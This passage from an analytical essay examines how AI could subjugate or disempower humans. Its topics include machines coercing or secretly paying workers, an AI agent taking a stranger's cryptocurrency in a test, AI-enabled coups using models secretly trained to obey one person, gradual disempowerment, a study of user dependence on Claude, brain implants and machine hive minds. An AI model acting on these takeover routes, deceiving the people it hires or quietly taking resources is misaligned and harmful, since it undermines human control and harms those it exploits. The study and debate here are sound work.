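In this case, the machine does best to pay people unless guarding them takes very few resources. But guarding may be one of the first jobs that machines can do with few resources, because watching someone through a camera or threatening them with a drone is easier than repairing a turbine. Machines could therefore become able to control workers before they can replace them. A machine with few robots would have to rely on human guards, or on threats against something people can't hide, as Colossus does with its nuclear weapons.

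Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that forced labor is most common in work that needs effort but little skill, and much rarer in work that needs care or long training for one particular employer. Workers have less reason to learn a skill if they expect an employer to exploit it. The jobs a machine would most need people for, such as maintaining power grids and making chips, need both skill and care, and a resentful engineer could do a lot of damage without being caught. It would be easier to force people to dig and carry, but robots will probably take over those jobs sooner.

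Paying people would often be simpler than enslaving them. An AI agent that can send messages and make payments can hire people online as any other customer does, and they need not know that the customer is a machine. The agent might not have earned the money, as when an OpenAI agent took a stranger's cryptocurrency during a test. Persuasion could be even cheaper if people believed they were working for a good cause or for their usual employer. Workers who can leave are not slaves, even if they are unknowingly helping a machine to take over.

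A machine could also mix these methods. It would probably threaten only the few people it couldn't do without or couldn't bribe. It would stop needing human labour once robots could mine, build and repair well enough to make more robots. A machine that expected this soon might prefer to keep workers content until then, since it would have little time to recover the cost of a prison system.

### Reasons to keep people who do no useful work

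After that, machines would need some other reason to leave people alive. One is that war is destructive. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that current law traps people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and go to court. An AI that could keep its earnings would risk losing them in a war, and people would benefit from letting it continue operating.

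Bargaining could make a difference while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. If the machines could win with almost no losses, people would need to have something they could withhold. The besieged humans in *R.U.R.* plan to bargain with the formula for making robots, but one of them has already burned it. An earlier promise from the machines might also help people if the machines needed other powerful agents to trust them. It is hard to know how much it would help, because a machine that breaks its word to people may still have good reasons to keep its word to its equals.

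Machines might also keep people as a source of information. Humans are the only known species to have built AI, and a machine trying to predict what other civilisations might do, if there are any, could learn something from studying humans. A small population would probably be enough, and eventually detailed records might do just as well.

The remaining possibility is that the machines care slightly about people. Acting on that concern would require them to give up very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy they collect by that fraction. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's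 $170 billion is about $77.

Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences that don't care about people will not spare them any sunlight. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, and in the same way a machine won't spare Earth just because the Sun is big. Yudkowsky adds that people could buy the light only if they could do more with it for the machines than the machines could do themselves.

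A reply to the essay's LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepts this conclusion but points out that it assumes the machines don't care about humans. If they care even a little, the small share of resources needed to keep humans alive becomes a reason for hope. Cappelen and his colleagues made a similar point about states that show some concern for foreigners. MIRI calculates that everyone alive could run on 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take perhaps a hundred times more, which is still well under a thousandth of that sunlight.

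Leaving humans alone might be harder at first. Earth is the nearest source of metal and energy for machines that start here, and working around its inhabitants could slow them down when speed matters most. Machines that cared only slightly about people might also keep only a few of them, or keep them in conditions they would never have chosen, like an animal in a zoo or a well-kept pet. But the machines would have no need to make these people work.

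## Could people lose their freedom without being conquered?

Machines that cared slightly about people might keep them without having to fight them. Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." People could also lose their freedom in two other ways that wouldn't require a war. They could lose it to whoever owns the machines, or they could lose it because governments and businesses stopped needing them, even if no machine sought power.

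### Pets of a kind machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that becoming a machine's pets would be a disaster, however well the machine treated us. Much AI safety research aims at "friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably cares about people. Sparrow argues that even if this research succeeded completely, people would be unfree, because the superintelligence would still have power over them, as a kind owner has over a pet.

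His argument draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that has no connection with the American party. On a more familiar view of liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. Republicans object that a slave with an easygoing master would then count as free. For Philip Pettit, the best-known republican philosopher of recent decades, freedom is the absence of domination. He says that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

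1. It has the capacity to interfere. It doesn't have to use this capacity, so a master who never gives an order is still a master.
2. It can interfere on an arbitrary basis, meaning at its own pleasure, with nothing to make it consider the interests or opinions of the people affected. A tax that parliament passes and voters can repeal is interference, but it isn't arbitrary in this sense.
3. It can interfere in certain choices that the other party is in a position to make. Domination can therefore be partial. An employer might dominate workers over their hours but have no power over whom they marry.

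A superintelligence able to overcome any human resistance would meet the first condition for almost every choice a person makes. It is less clear that it would meet the second, because a friendly machine would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. For Pettit, power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest it, meaning that anyone can challenge the reasons behind a decision and the challenge can succeed. A government has to justify itself to its citizens, who can ultimately remove it if it fails to convince them.

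This demand also rules out a more modest kind of friendly AI that asks people what they want and then does it, because people would only be making requests if the machine could ignore their decision without consequence.

Pettit adds a practical check called the "eyeball test". In a free society, people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery because nobody lives at anybody else's mercy. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to plan their lives while worrying about how it might react. The test is less reliable than the three conditions because it works only if people know whether they are at another's mercy. The inventor in "With Folded Hands" would pass it because the robots made him content by operating on his brain.

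### Is a kind machine really a master?

Sparrow argues that a machine could dominate people even if it never wanted to act against them, because domination depends on power rather than motive. People would still be unfree if the machine could harm them should its wishes change. He grants that a design that made it impossible for the machine to want to act against people might preserve their freedom, but he is unsure whether such a machine would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence.

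A dam could drown everyone in the valley below it, but it does not dominate them, because it makes no choices. A machine that could not wish to interfere would be more like the dam than a master. Sparrow's better point is that engineers who made a machine's motives permanent would also make their own mistakes permanent. If the machine had a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, nobody could contest it. A machine that accepted correction would avoid this problem only as long as people could insist on the correction.

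Institutions might also restrain a powerful machine, as they restrain armies. Most armies could overthrow the government they serve, but in established democracies they rarely try, because of the law, rival forces and the soldiers' own loyalties. If there were many powerful AI systems, some could audit or judge the others. Sparrow assumes a machine that can defeat any attempt to limit it. He takes this assumption from the literature on superintelligence, and says he struggles to form an opinion on whether such a machine is coming. For weaker machines, his argument shows only that people should keep the means to stop them. But if only machines could check other machines, people would still depend on the machines continuing to agree about how to treat humans.

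People already accept much dependence on others. A patient under anaesthetic can't contest anything the surgeon does, though the patient usually chose the surgeon and can go to court afterwards. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for republicans. A few heads of state could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours, and most of those people have no say in the matter. If this counts as domination, nearly everyone is already unfree to some extent, and a superintelligence would make their condition much worse. Sparrow could accept that, but it suggests that the mere capacity to interfere is a crude measure of domination, and that we should also ask how likely anyone is to use it.

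Some people would take the bargain anyway. A parent whose child has a disease only the machine can cure may not care much about the eyeball test. Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes have good reason to agree to become AI's pets, but says the benefits would have to be spectacular. He thinks concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

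Some advocates of legal freedoms for AI argue that humanity could lose most of its influence and still be better off. They compare people to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which lost its dominance over a century or two while many of its members grew richer by investing in industry. Like Salib and Goldstein, they expect AI systems with legal rights to have less reason for violence, and they think people would share in the wealth these systems created. Some of them add that AI systems with rich minds would deserve freedom for the same reasons people do.

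That last point reverses Sparrow's argument. If machines can be persons, people who delete or retrain them at will are dominating them. Sparrow himself sees a profound tension between AI's freedom and ours.

The comparison with the aristocracy is less convincing. British landowners kept their seats in Parliament and their influence over the courts for much of their decline, so they could defend their property while others overtook them. Russian landowners suddenly lost that protection in 1917 and lost their estates as a result. People who were rich but powerless under AI would lack the political influence that protected British landowners, so they could only hope to keep their property.

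### How institutions could stop needing people

Sparrow starts with a machine that already has overwhelming power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people might give up their power bit by bit, without any AI system trying to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but more because these systems can't function without people. This second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

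In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and labour has received about 60% of national income for more than a century. A person can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the coffee drinker has earned some too. If AI did most of the work and wages collapsed, much less money would pass through workers' hands, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Competition would push even reluctant firms to hand work and decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment would lose ground to rivals that let AI decide. Students would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, leaving fewer skilled people for firms that still wanted to hire them.

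Culture depends on people to carry it. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as competing for human hosts, much as parasites and helpful microbes do. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems came to produce, recommend and even consume most writing and entertainment, an ideology could thrive among machines regardless of its effect on people. AI could also refine propaganda and addictive entertainment faster than people learned to resist them.

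States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need encouraged rulers to educate their subjects and give them political rights. Even a dictator has to recruit people for the secret police, and they can refuse orders. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. With automated surveillance and weapons, it would also have less reason to fear a revolt.

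Kulveit and colleagues argue that a working institution may not be able to make up for a failing one. If wages collapsed, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this would move the problem to the state. Citizens who once financed the government would now live on its payments, so they would lose influence over it while it gained power over them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say in what happens. One comparison is with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and culture have in some ways flourished with modern technology even though they remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because supply chains no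 longer serve them. Kulveit and colleagues liken people at this point to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system that feeds them. Unlike cattle, these people would be of no use to the system, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction.

If people could neither refuse what these systems did to them nor live outside them, they would be subjugated, even though nobody had planned it. Pettit might not call it domination, since a market has no will of its own. There would be no master to petition or overthrow, but people could lose their freedom just as completely.

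### Would everyone lose out?

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this process would be much more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to disempower everyone. Even if human labour became worthless, people would still own the machines, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between them might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly add computing power. Governments could also tax the machines' earnings. As long as people had most of the money, they would still decide what sold, including films and books, and so keep some influence over culture.

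Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counter-argument, which draws a different lesson from the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned much of the country's wealth when industrialisation began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning a large share of the old economy did not guarantee them as large a share of the new one. People today could try to avoid this by buying shares in everything, but that is hard when technology keeps creating new industries, some of them privately held.

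The essay is more convincing when it asks how the most powerful people would lose control. It supposes that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of America and China. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, these people could ask them for honest advice and would learn that they were about to lose everything. They would also be few enough to negotiate with one another. The essay guesses that all humans losing power while AI is reliably under control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

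That figure is only a guess, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. AI would probably have to be somewhat misaligned to disempower the owners as well. In one scenario from the essay, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers who prefer flattering advice to the truth. People who hand over more control to AI get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify giving up that control. No AI is plotting against anyone, but the machines gradually spend more of the world's resources on projects of no value to people. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected. It could still be unstable, because people would also have millions of fast AI systems working on the remaining misalignment.

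Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist these changes. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe each change as reinforcing the next but say little about the conflict that might interrupt the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later attacked threshing machines. This time, many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI quite differently. The expectation of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrived.

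This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people lose influence smoothly everywhere, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. The machine-breakers didn't stop mechanisation, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would make later revolts easier to suppress. They also argue that countries that held back to protect their citizens would lose power to those that didn't. Resistance probably has its best chance early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

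The 2026 essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises another criticism, that the argument depends on institutions already serving people well enough for mistakes to be corrected. If institutions serve people worse than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, remedies that rely on them may fail, which would make the danger harder to fix but wouldn't remove it.

### What the later work adds

A follow-up, *Memetic Capture* (2026), says the decline would start in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to run the economy and the state. It says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results, but it cites a 2014 book chapter for this, which is too old to show what such algorithms did to politics over the next decade.

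*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes how this could happen in government. In its scenario, officials keep responding to visible emergencies and neglect the slow loss of human influence. People delegate more to AI because it is more efficient, and as they do, they lose the ability to judge its work. Elections still take place, but representatives mostly approve what the algorithms recommend.

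This helps answer a point in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on holding AI agents liable for their actions. It says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They may well keep these powers, but Sahoo's voters have them too, and they protect people only if their representatives can understand what they are approving and can reject it without serious harm.

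*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, compares future governments to states that live on oil revenue. It says that most citizens of such states are desperately poor, and gives Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. That is wrong about both countries. Most of their citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government, which makes them a better example of relative disempowerment. Norway complicates the comparison because it grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, so citizens who can hold their government to account before AI takes over most work may have a better chance of keeping that power.

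*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of people giving up control to AI. Anthropic researchers and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that might distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's own value judgements, or lead the person to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

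Some users asked Claude to script their romantic messages word for word, including when to send them, and came back for the next one. Others called Claude "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude had written because the words did not feel like their own.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average and became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase is hard to interpret, since the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed. The approval is more worrying because it suggests that a company that trains its models to please users could encourage dependence without meaning to. Still, the study measured risk within single conversations, and a person can take bad advice about a relationship without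 losing any influence over the government or the economy.

### Rule by the people who own the machines

If only the owners of AI kept control, everyone else would be at their mercy. The Harvard historian Jill Lepore gave a much-publicised warning of this in August, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She calls what she sees emerging "the factory farming of humans" and writes that people seem to be becoming to machines what animals became to people. Butler made a similar comparison, but he expected the domestication to be comfortable. Lepore is referring to the way companies sort people by their data and isolate them from one another, not to human farms like the ones Warwick predicted.

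In an interview for Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore describes the "artificial state" as both a fantasy and something that people are now building. In it, machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent, and nobody elected the corporations' owners. Lepore objects to private companies taking over the job of government, but not to every use of computers in government. American officials have counted the census with tabulating machines since the late nineteenth century, and such machines can help an elected government do its job.

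According to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*, Lepore's book argues that a handful of billionaires, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, steer a system that only appears to run itself. Lepore calls 2026 the year of the first AI election, in which voters ask chatbots how to vote and campaigns use AI to tailor their advertisements. She also blames citizens for posting about politics online and then not voting.

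Pettit's conditions help to show how far this has gone. The owners of large platforms can interfere a great deal in what people read and see, often as they please. But people can still contest what the owners do. Lepore reports that voters from both main parties across the United States have been removing officials who approved data centres. She thinks the trend may already be turning, and insists that "it's not foreordained". The artificial state is therefore more convincing as a warning about what could happen than as a description of how people live now.

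Lepore also repeats the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's argument that Bostrom's single-minded paperclip maker describes a modern corporation, and that there is no reason to expect real robots to behave that way unless corporations make them do so. The resemblance supports Bostrom more than it undermines him. If organisations of ordinary people can do serious harm in pursuit of profit without hating anyone, a machine with a narrow goal could presumably do the same.

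Power could also become concentrated much faster than Lepore describes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes slow concentration from an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, and considers the coup more worrying because it would leave power in fewer hands. Past coups needed soldiers, and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and any of these people could refuse. Automated forces that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle. A government might not even know that its machines had been secretly trained to obey someone else.

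This would be subjugation by people who use machines, which changes which safeguards would help. A machine that always obeys its owner is a good safeguard against rule by machines, but it is also what a would-be dictator needs. Sparrow's friendly AI has the opposite problem, since a machine could refuse a dictator's orders only if it had some independence from human control. Developers could try to build machines that obey lawful orders and refuse to help anyone seize power. Somebody would still have to decide which orders are lawful and be able to check that the machines had learned this.

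### Would people notice, and could they undo it?

The three ways of losing freedom would differ in speed and in how easily people could recognise and reverse them. The table gives rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Who or what has power | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind machines | Depends on how they gained power, possibly fast | People would probably know, but many might not mind | Only if the machines allowed it |
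| Institutions that no longer need people | Probably years or decades | Low, because elections and prosperity could continue | Good at first, then steadily worse |
| Human owners of AI | Days for a coup, years for slow concentration | High for a coup, lower for growing private influence | Depends on whether the rulers still need other people |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over civilisation with no realistic way of getting it back. Delegating a decision doesn't count if people can still change the rules or take back the authority. A superintelligence that could defeat any resistance would permanently disempower people at once, even if it were kind.

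Gradual disempowerment would leave more time to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that much of the work can wait, since people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have better AI to help them. That is reasonable if people notice in time. Rising incomes could hide the loss of influence for years, and Sahoo's officials would be busy with more obvious emergencies.

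Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to start measuring it, for example by tracking how many major business decisions AI makes and what share of the economy its work accounts for. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI to delay the problem rather than solve it, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

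Rule by human owners seems the easiest to reverse, because people have overthrown other people many times. The publisher's description of Lepore's book points out that feudalism, fascism and slavery have all been dismantled. But feudal lords and slaveholders lived off the labour of the people they ruled, and fascist governments needed millions of people to fight for them. A ruler whose machines did the work and provided security would have much less to fear from ordinary people, though rivals or old age could still end that ruler's power.

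## Could humans be absorbed into a machine collective?

The Borg assimilate their victims by giving them implants and joining them to a hive mind. Kind machines, indifferent institutions and human owners could all take away people's freedom without touching their brains. To assimilate people, real machines would have to read a person's brain, write to it, override the person's will and link the brain to many others. Surgeons and engineers can already read a little from a brain and write a little to it, but nobody has a method for taking over a person's will or joining several people into one mind.

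### Reading a brain

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. Most current ones record. Electrodes pick up neurons' electrical activity while the user tries to move a hand or say a word. Software learns which patterns go with which attempts, and can then turn new attempts into cursor movements or speech. So these devices mostly decode attempted movements, including those of the mouth, rather than thoughts in general.

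Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull from Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, and a robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. According to Reuters, Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the number had passed 30 by November, when the American regulator approved a larger trial that could support a later application to sell the implant.

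Engineers often measure the speed of these devices in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives 3.7 bits per second as the best result in a 2017 Stanford study. Several Neuralink users have since passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that people typically manage with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Musk has predicted rates of 100 or even 1,000 bits per second.

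Other implants turn attempted speech into words. Casey Harrell has the paralysing disease ALS, and his speech is very hard to understand. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

Synchron, another company, avoids opening the skull. Surgeons pass its device up through the jugular vein to a blood vessel near the motor cortex. The electrodes record through the vessel wall, so they get less information. Ten people have received the first version, and one of them has used it for over five years, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). In November the company paused enrolling people for the second version because of a problem with a wire inside the body.

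| Interface | Electrodes | People | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 1,024, on threads in the cortex | More than 30 | Over 10 bits per second for some users |
| Harrell's implant | 256, in a speech area of the cortex | One participant in a wider trial | 56 words a minute |
| Paradromics | Hundreds of recording channels in the cortex | First long-term user in June 2026 | Own sentences in real time, no rate given |
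| Synchron | A small number, inside a blood vessel | 10 with the first version | About 1 to 2 bits per second, by a rival's estimate |

The count of 1,024 electrodes comes from Basenor's *Neuralink's ALS Patient Kenneth Can Think to Speak Again*. Not every electrode works, and in Neuralink's second participant only 39% did. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even if all 1,024 worked, there would be one electrode for every 84 million neurons. The estimate for Synchron comes from its rival Paradromics' *Clinical Study*, which also reports more than 200 bits per second for Paradromics' own device. Paradromics made that measurement before its first long-term human implant, so it is weak evidence of what a patient can do.

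Paradromics has also found distinct patterns of brain activity for speech that its first participant attempted and speech that she only imagined. This result comes closest to reading private thoughts. But detecting a pattern that accompanies inner speech is much easier than transcribing whatever someone is thinking, and the company trained its software with a willing participant.

China approved a brain implant from Neuracle for clinical use in March, Chu reports in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, so these devices are starting to leave the laboratory. Their long-term safety is still uncertain. Tu (2026) found in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term follow-up is incomplete. Neuralink also took almost three years to implant its device in its first thirty or so people,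 all of them volunteers, so a machine collective would need a much faster method than neurosurgery to absorb a city.

### Writing to a brain, and taking over its owner's will

Doctors have sent signals into the nervous system for decades. Cochlear implants give deaf people a sense of hearing by stimulating a nerve in the ear, and electrodes deep in the brain reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Newer companies want to send more detailed information. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists an upcoming trial of artificial vision, which follows an implant in a blind cat. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose single implant both stimulated the brain to help recovery and let the patient control a computer. Neuralink also received a patent in November for neurons that would grow into the brain from its surface. According to Inside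 BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), a camera or electrodes would read these neurons and light would send signals to them, though the patented idea may never work in a person.

In the middle of the twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by applying a current to their motor cortex while they were awake during surgery. The patients told him that he had caused the movement and they had not. The current controlled their muscles without changing their will.

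Stimulation can also produce an urge. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported that a current in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, made patients want to move a hand or their lips. A stronger current convinced them they had moved when they had not. This is more disturbing than Penfield's result because the urge felt like the patient's own. Still, the urge was only to make a simple movement, and it stopped when the current did.

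An experiment on rats shows how someone might get more obedience from the same crude tools. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues steered rats by remote control. One electrode simulated a touch on the rat's left or right whiskers, and another stimulated a reward pathway when the rat turned correctly. The rats learned to turn on cue, and the researchers guided them over obstacles. This is a fast form of animal training. A captor could probably do something similar to a person with pleasure or pain. That would be horrific, but the victim would be obeying to gain a reward or avoid pain, as people already do when bribed or threatened.

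None of these methods can make a person believe a chosen statement or serve a chosen cause. Deep brain stimulation sometimes makes Parkinson's patients euphoric or impulsive, so it can change what people want in a general way, but doctors can't use it to create a particular desire. To do that, they would have to know how a brain stores its goals, then change the right connections among billions without damaging the person's memory and skills. The Borg had to do this to Picard, removing his loyalty to Starfleet while keeping his knowledge of it.

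### Linking brains

Scientists have linked human brains, though only to pass very simple messages. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment at the University of Washington, two people watched a game in which a block falls towards a gap, and each decided whether the block needed turning. Electrodes on their scalps detected each decision, a single bit of information. A magnetic pulse then made a third person, who could not see the gap, perceive a flash of light for "yes". Five groups of three got the right result about 81% of the time.

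Better electrodes would raise the speed, but a deeper difficulty is that each brain develops its own connections, so the pattern that accompanies a word in one person's brain has no fixed meaning in another's. Engineers have to train the software separately for each user. A link between two brains would therefore need a common code, and the obvious one is language. A device that decoded one person's silent sentence and played it into another's ear would let them communicate, as a telephone does, but it would not turn them into one agent. No one knows how to do that, and it isn't even clear what would count as success.

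### Merging by choice

Some people who fear superior machines want to join them. Kevin Warwick, who forecast that machines would enslave humans, had a chip that opened doors for him put in his arm in 1998. In 2002 surgeons connected 100 electrodes to a nerve in the same arm, and he used them to control a robotic hand across the Atlantic. His wife had electrodes in her arm too, and each could feel a pulse when the other's hand moved. He concluded that people should upgrade themselves rather than be left behind.

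Musk argued similarly in 2016 that people risked becoming like house cats to a superior AI, and that a digital layer in the brain might prevent it. He thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people get information out of their heads through fingers or speech. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expects tiny robots in the blood to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s, and eventually to multiply human intelligence. Both men think people who are part AI would have no reason to fear it.

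Companies have begun to promote this idea along with the medical one. Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, calls his company's implant a "conduit between human intention and AI". Contrary Research writes that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe. So far, implants have succeeded only in restoring abilities lost to disease or injury. Communicating at 56 words a minute transformed Harrell's life, but it would be a step down for most people.

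The first difficulty with enhancement is that the brain may be the slow part. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at Caltech, estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle. If that is right, Neuralink's fastest users may already be close to the limit, and a faster connection would mostly carry data that nobody meant to send.

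Suppose, for illustration, that a decision takes one minute of machine work, nine minutes of human thought and one minute of typing. A perfect implant would remove the typing, cutting a merged person's total from eleven minutes to ten. A machine that doesn't consult the human would finish in one. As machines get faster, human thought takes up a larger share of the time, so the pressure to leave the human out grows. The merged person could avoid this by letting the machine part make the decisions, but then only the machine part would be keeping up.

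Kurzweil would reply that future implants will add to thought itself, not just transmit its results. Such implants would avoid the bottleneck if they worked, but they are the part of the plan furthest from what engineers can do now, and artificial minds will probably be developed first.

Access to the brain would also give others a new way to control people. Whoever maintains an implant can change its software or stop supporting it, and a criminal or a hostile AI might hack it. Tu includes losing functions that participants have come to depend on among the harms doctors should record. A device that only records would mostly threaten privacy and independence, but one that also stimulates the brain could give its controller some influence over movement or mood. In Pettit's terms, the company would have a capacity to interfere in choices that nobody could previously reach, even if it never used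 that capacity.

Merger is a poor defence against a misaligned AI, since it gives that AI access to the one place where people can still think in private. It makes more sense for someone who already trusts the AI and wants to share its abilities. Even then, the choice might not stay free for long. If employers came to prefer workers with implants, people would have to give up their careers to keep their brains unaltered.

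### Could machines form a hive mind?

A hive mind would be much easier to build out of machines than out of people. A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A company can copy the weights exactly and run thousands of copies at once. The copies start with the same knowledge and skills, though each then works on a different conversation or task.

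Copies can also learn together during training. Each copy processes different data and works out how every weight should change. The computers average these changes and give every copy the result:

new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) / n.

Suppose the same weight is 0.50 in two copies. Based on its own data, one copy would raise the weight by 0.04, and the other would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies move to 0.51. After many such steps, each copy has learned from data that it never processed. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy, whereas human brains have no matching set of connections to average.

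Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, regards the ability to share knowledge directly as a decisive advantage of digital minds. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, each carrying perhaps a hundred bits, and the pupil has to work out how to change their own brain to match. Copies of a model can exchange billions of numbers instead. Hinton compares them to 10,000 people who all know whatever any one of them has learned.

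The comparison fits training well, but it fits the models people use much less well. Once developers release a model, its weights normally stop changing. If one copy finds a useful trick while helping a customer, the others don't learn it unless the developers train on that conversation or the copy leaves a note others can read. The agents in the Hugging Face attack passed on what they found by posting messages, much as people would.

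In 2024 Andrea Soltoggio of Loughborough University and colleagues proposed closing this gap. Their paper, funded by the American military research agency DARPA, describes a "collective AI" made of many units that keep learning after release and pass new skills to one another. Marshall (2024) reported the proposal in the *Independent* under the headline *Future of AI will be like the Borg in Star Trek*. Soltoggio himself said that such sharing "bears a striking resemblance" to the abilities of the Borg.

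He meant only that the machines would share knowledge. His examples are a security program that spots a threat and warns the others, rescue robots that adapt to a disaster site, and medical agents that combine general research with a patient's own details. According to the university's press release, reprinted in SciTechDaily's *The Rise of AI* (2025), the units would keep their own objectives and their independence from the collective. Soltoggio calls this "a democracy of AI agents" and thinks it would make domination by a few large systems less likely. Borg drones have no objectives of their own, so the proposal lacks what makes the Borg frightening.

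A unit's independence would be useful only if it lasted. Soltoggio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful knowledge could spread quickly through such a network. A new skill can also change how an agent behaves even if its stated objective stays the same, so their safeguard would have to let each unit reject knowledge and skills offered by others.

Researchers have several ways to share learning without merging the learners. In *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (2017), agents with different tasks build up common knowledge without sharing their own models' parameters. *Node Learning* (2026) proposes that devices trade partial updates when they happen to meet, or train one model to imitate another, with no central coordinator. According to *Networked AI* (November 2026), existing methods mostly deal with isolated learners or small groups. Soltoggio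 also predicted that large models which can't share or keep learning would not survive. Two years later, they are still the strongest AI systems available, though they may yet disappear.

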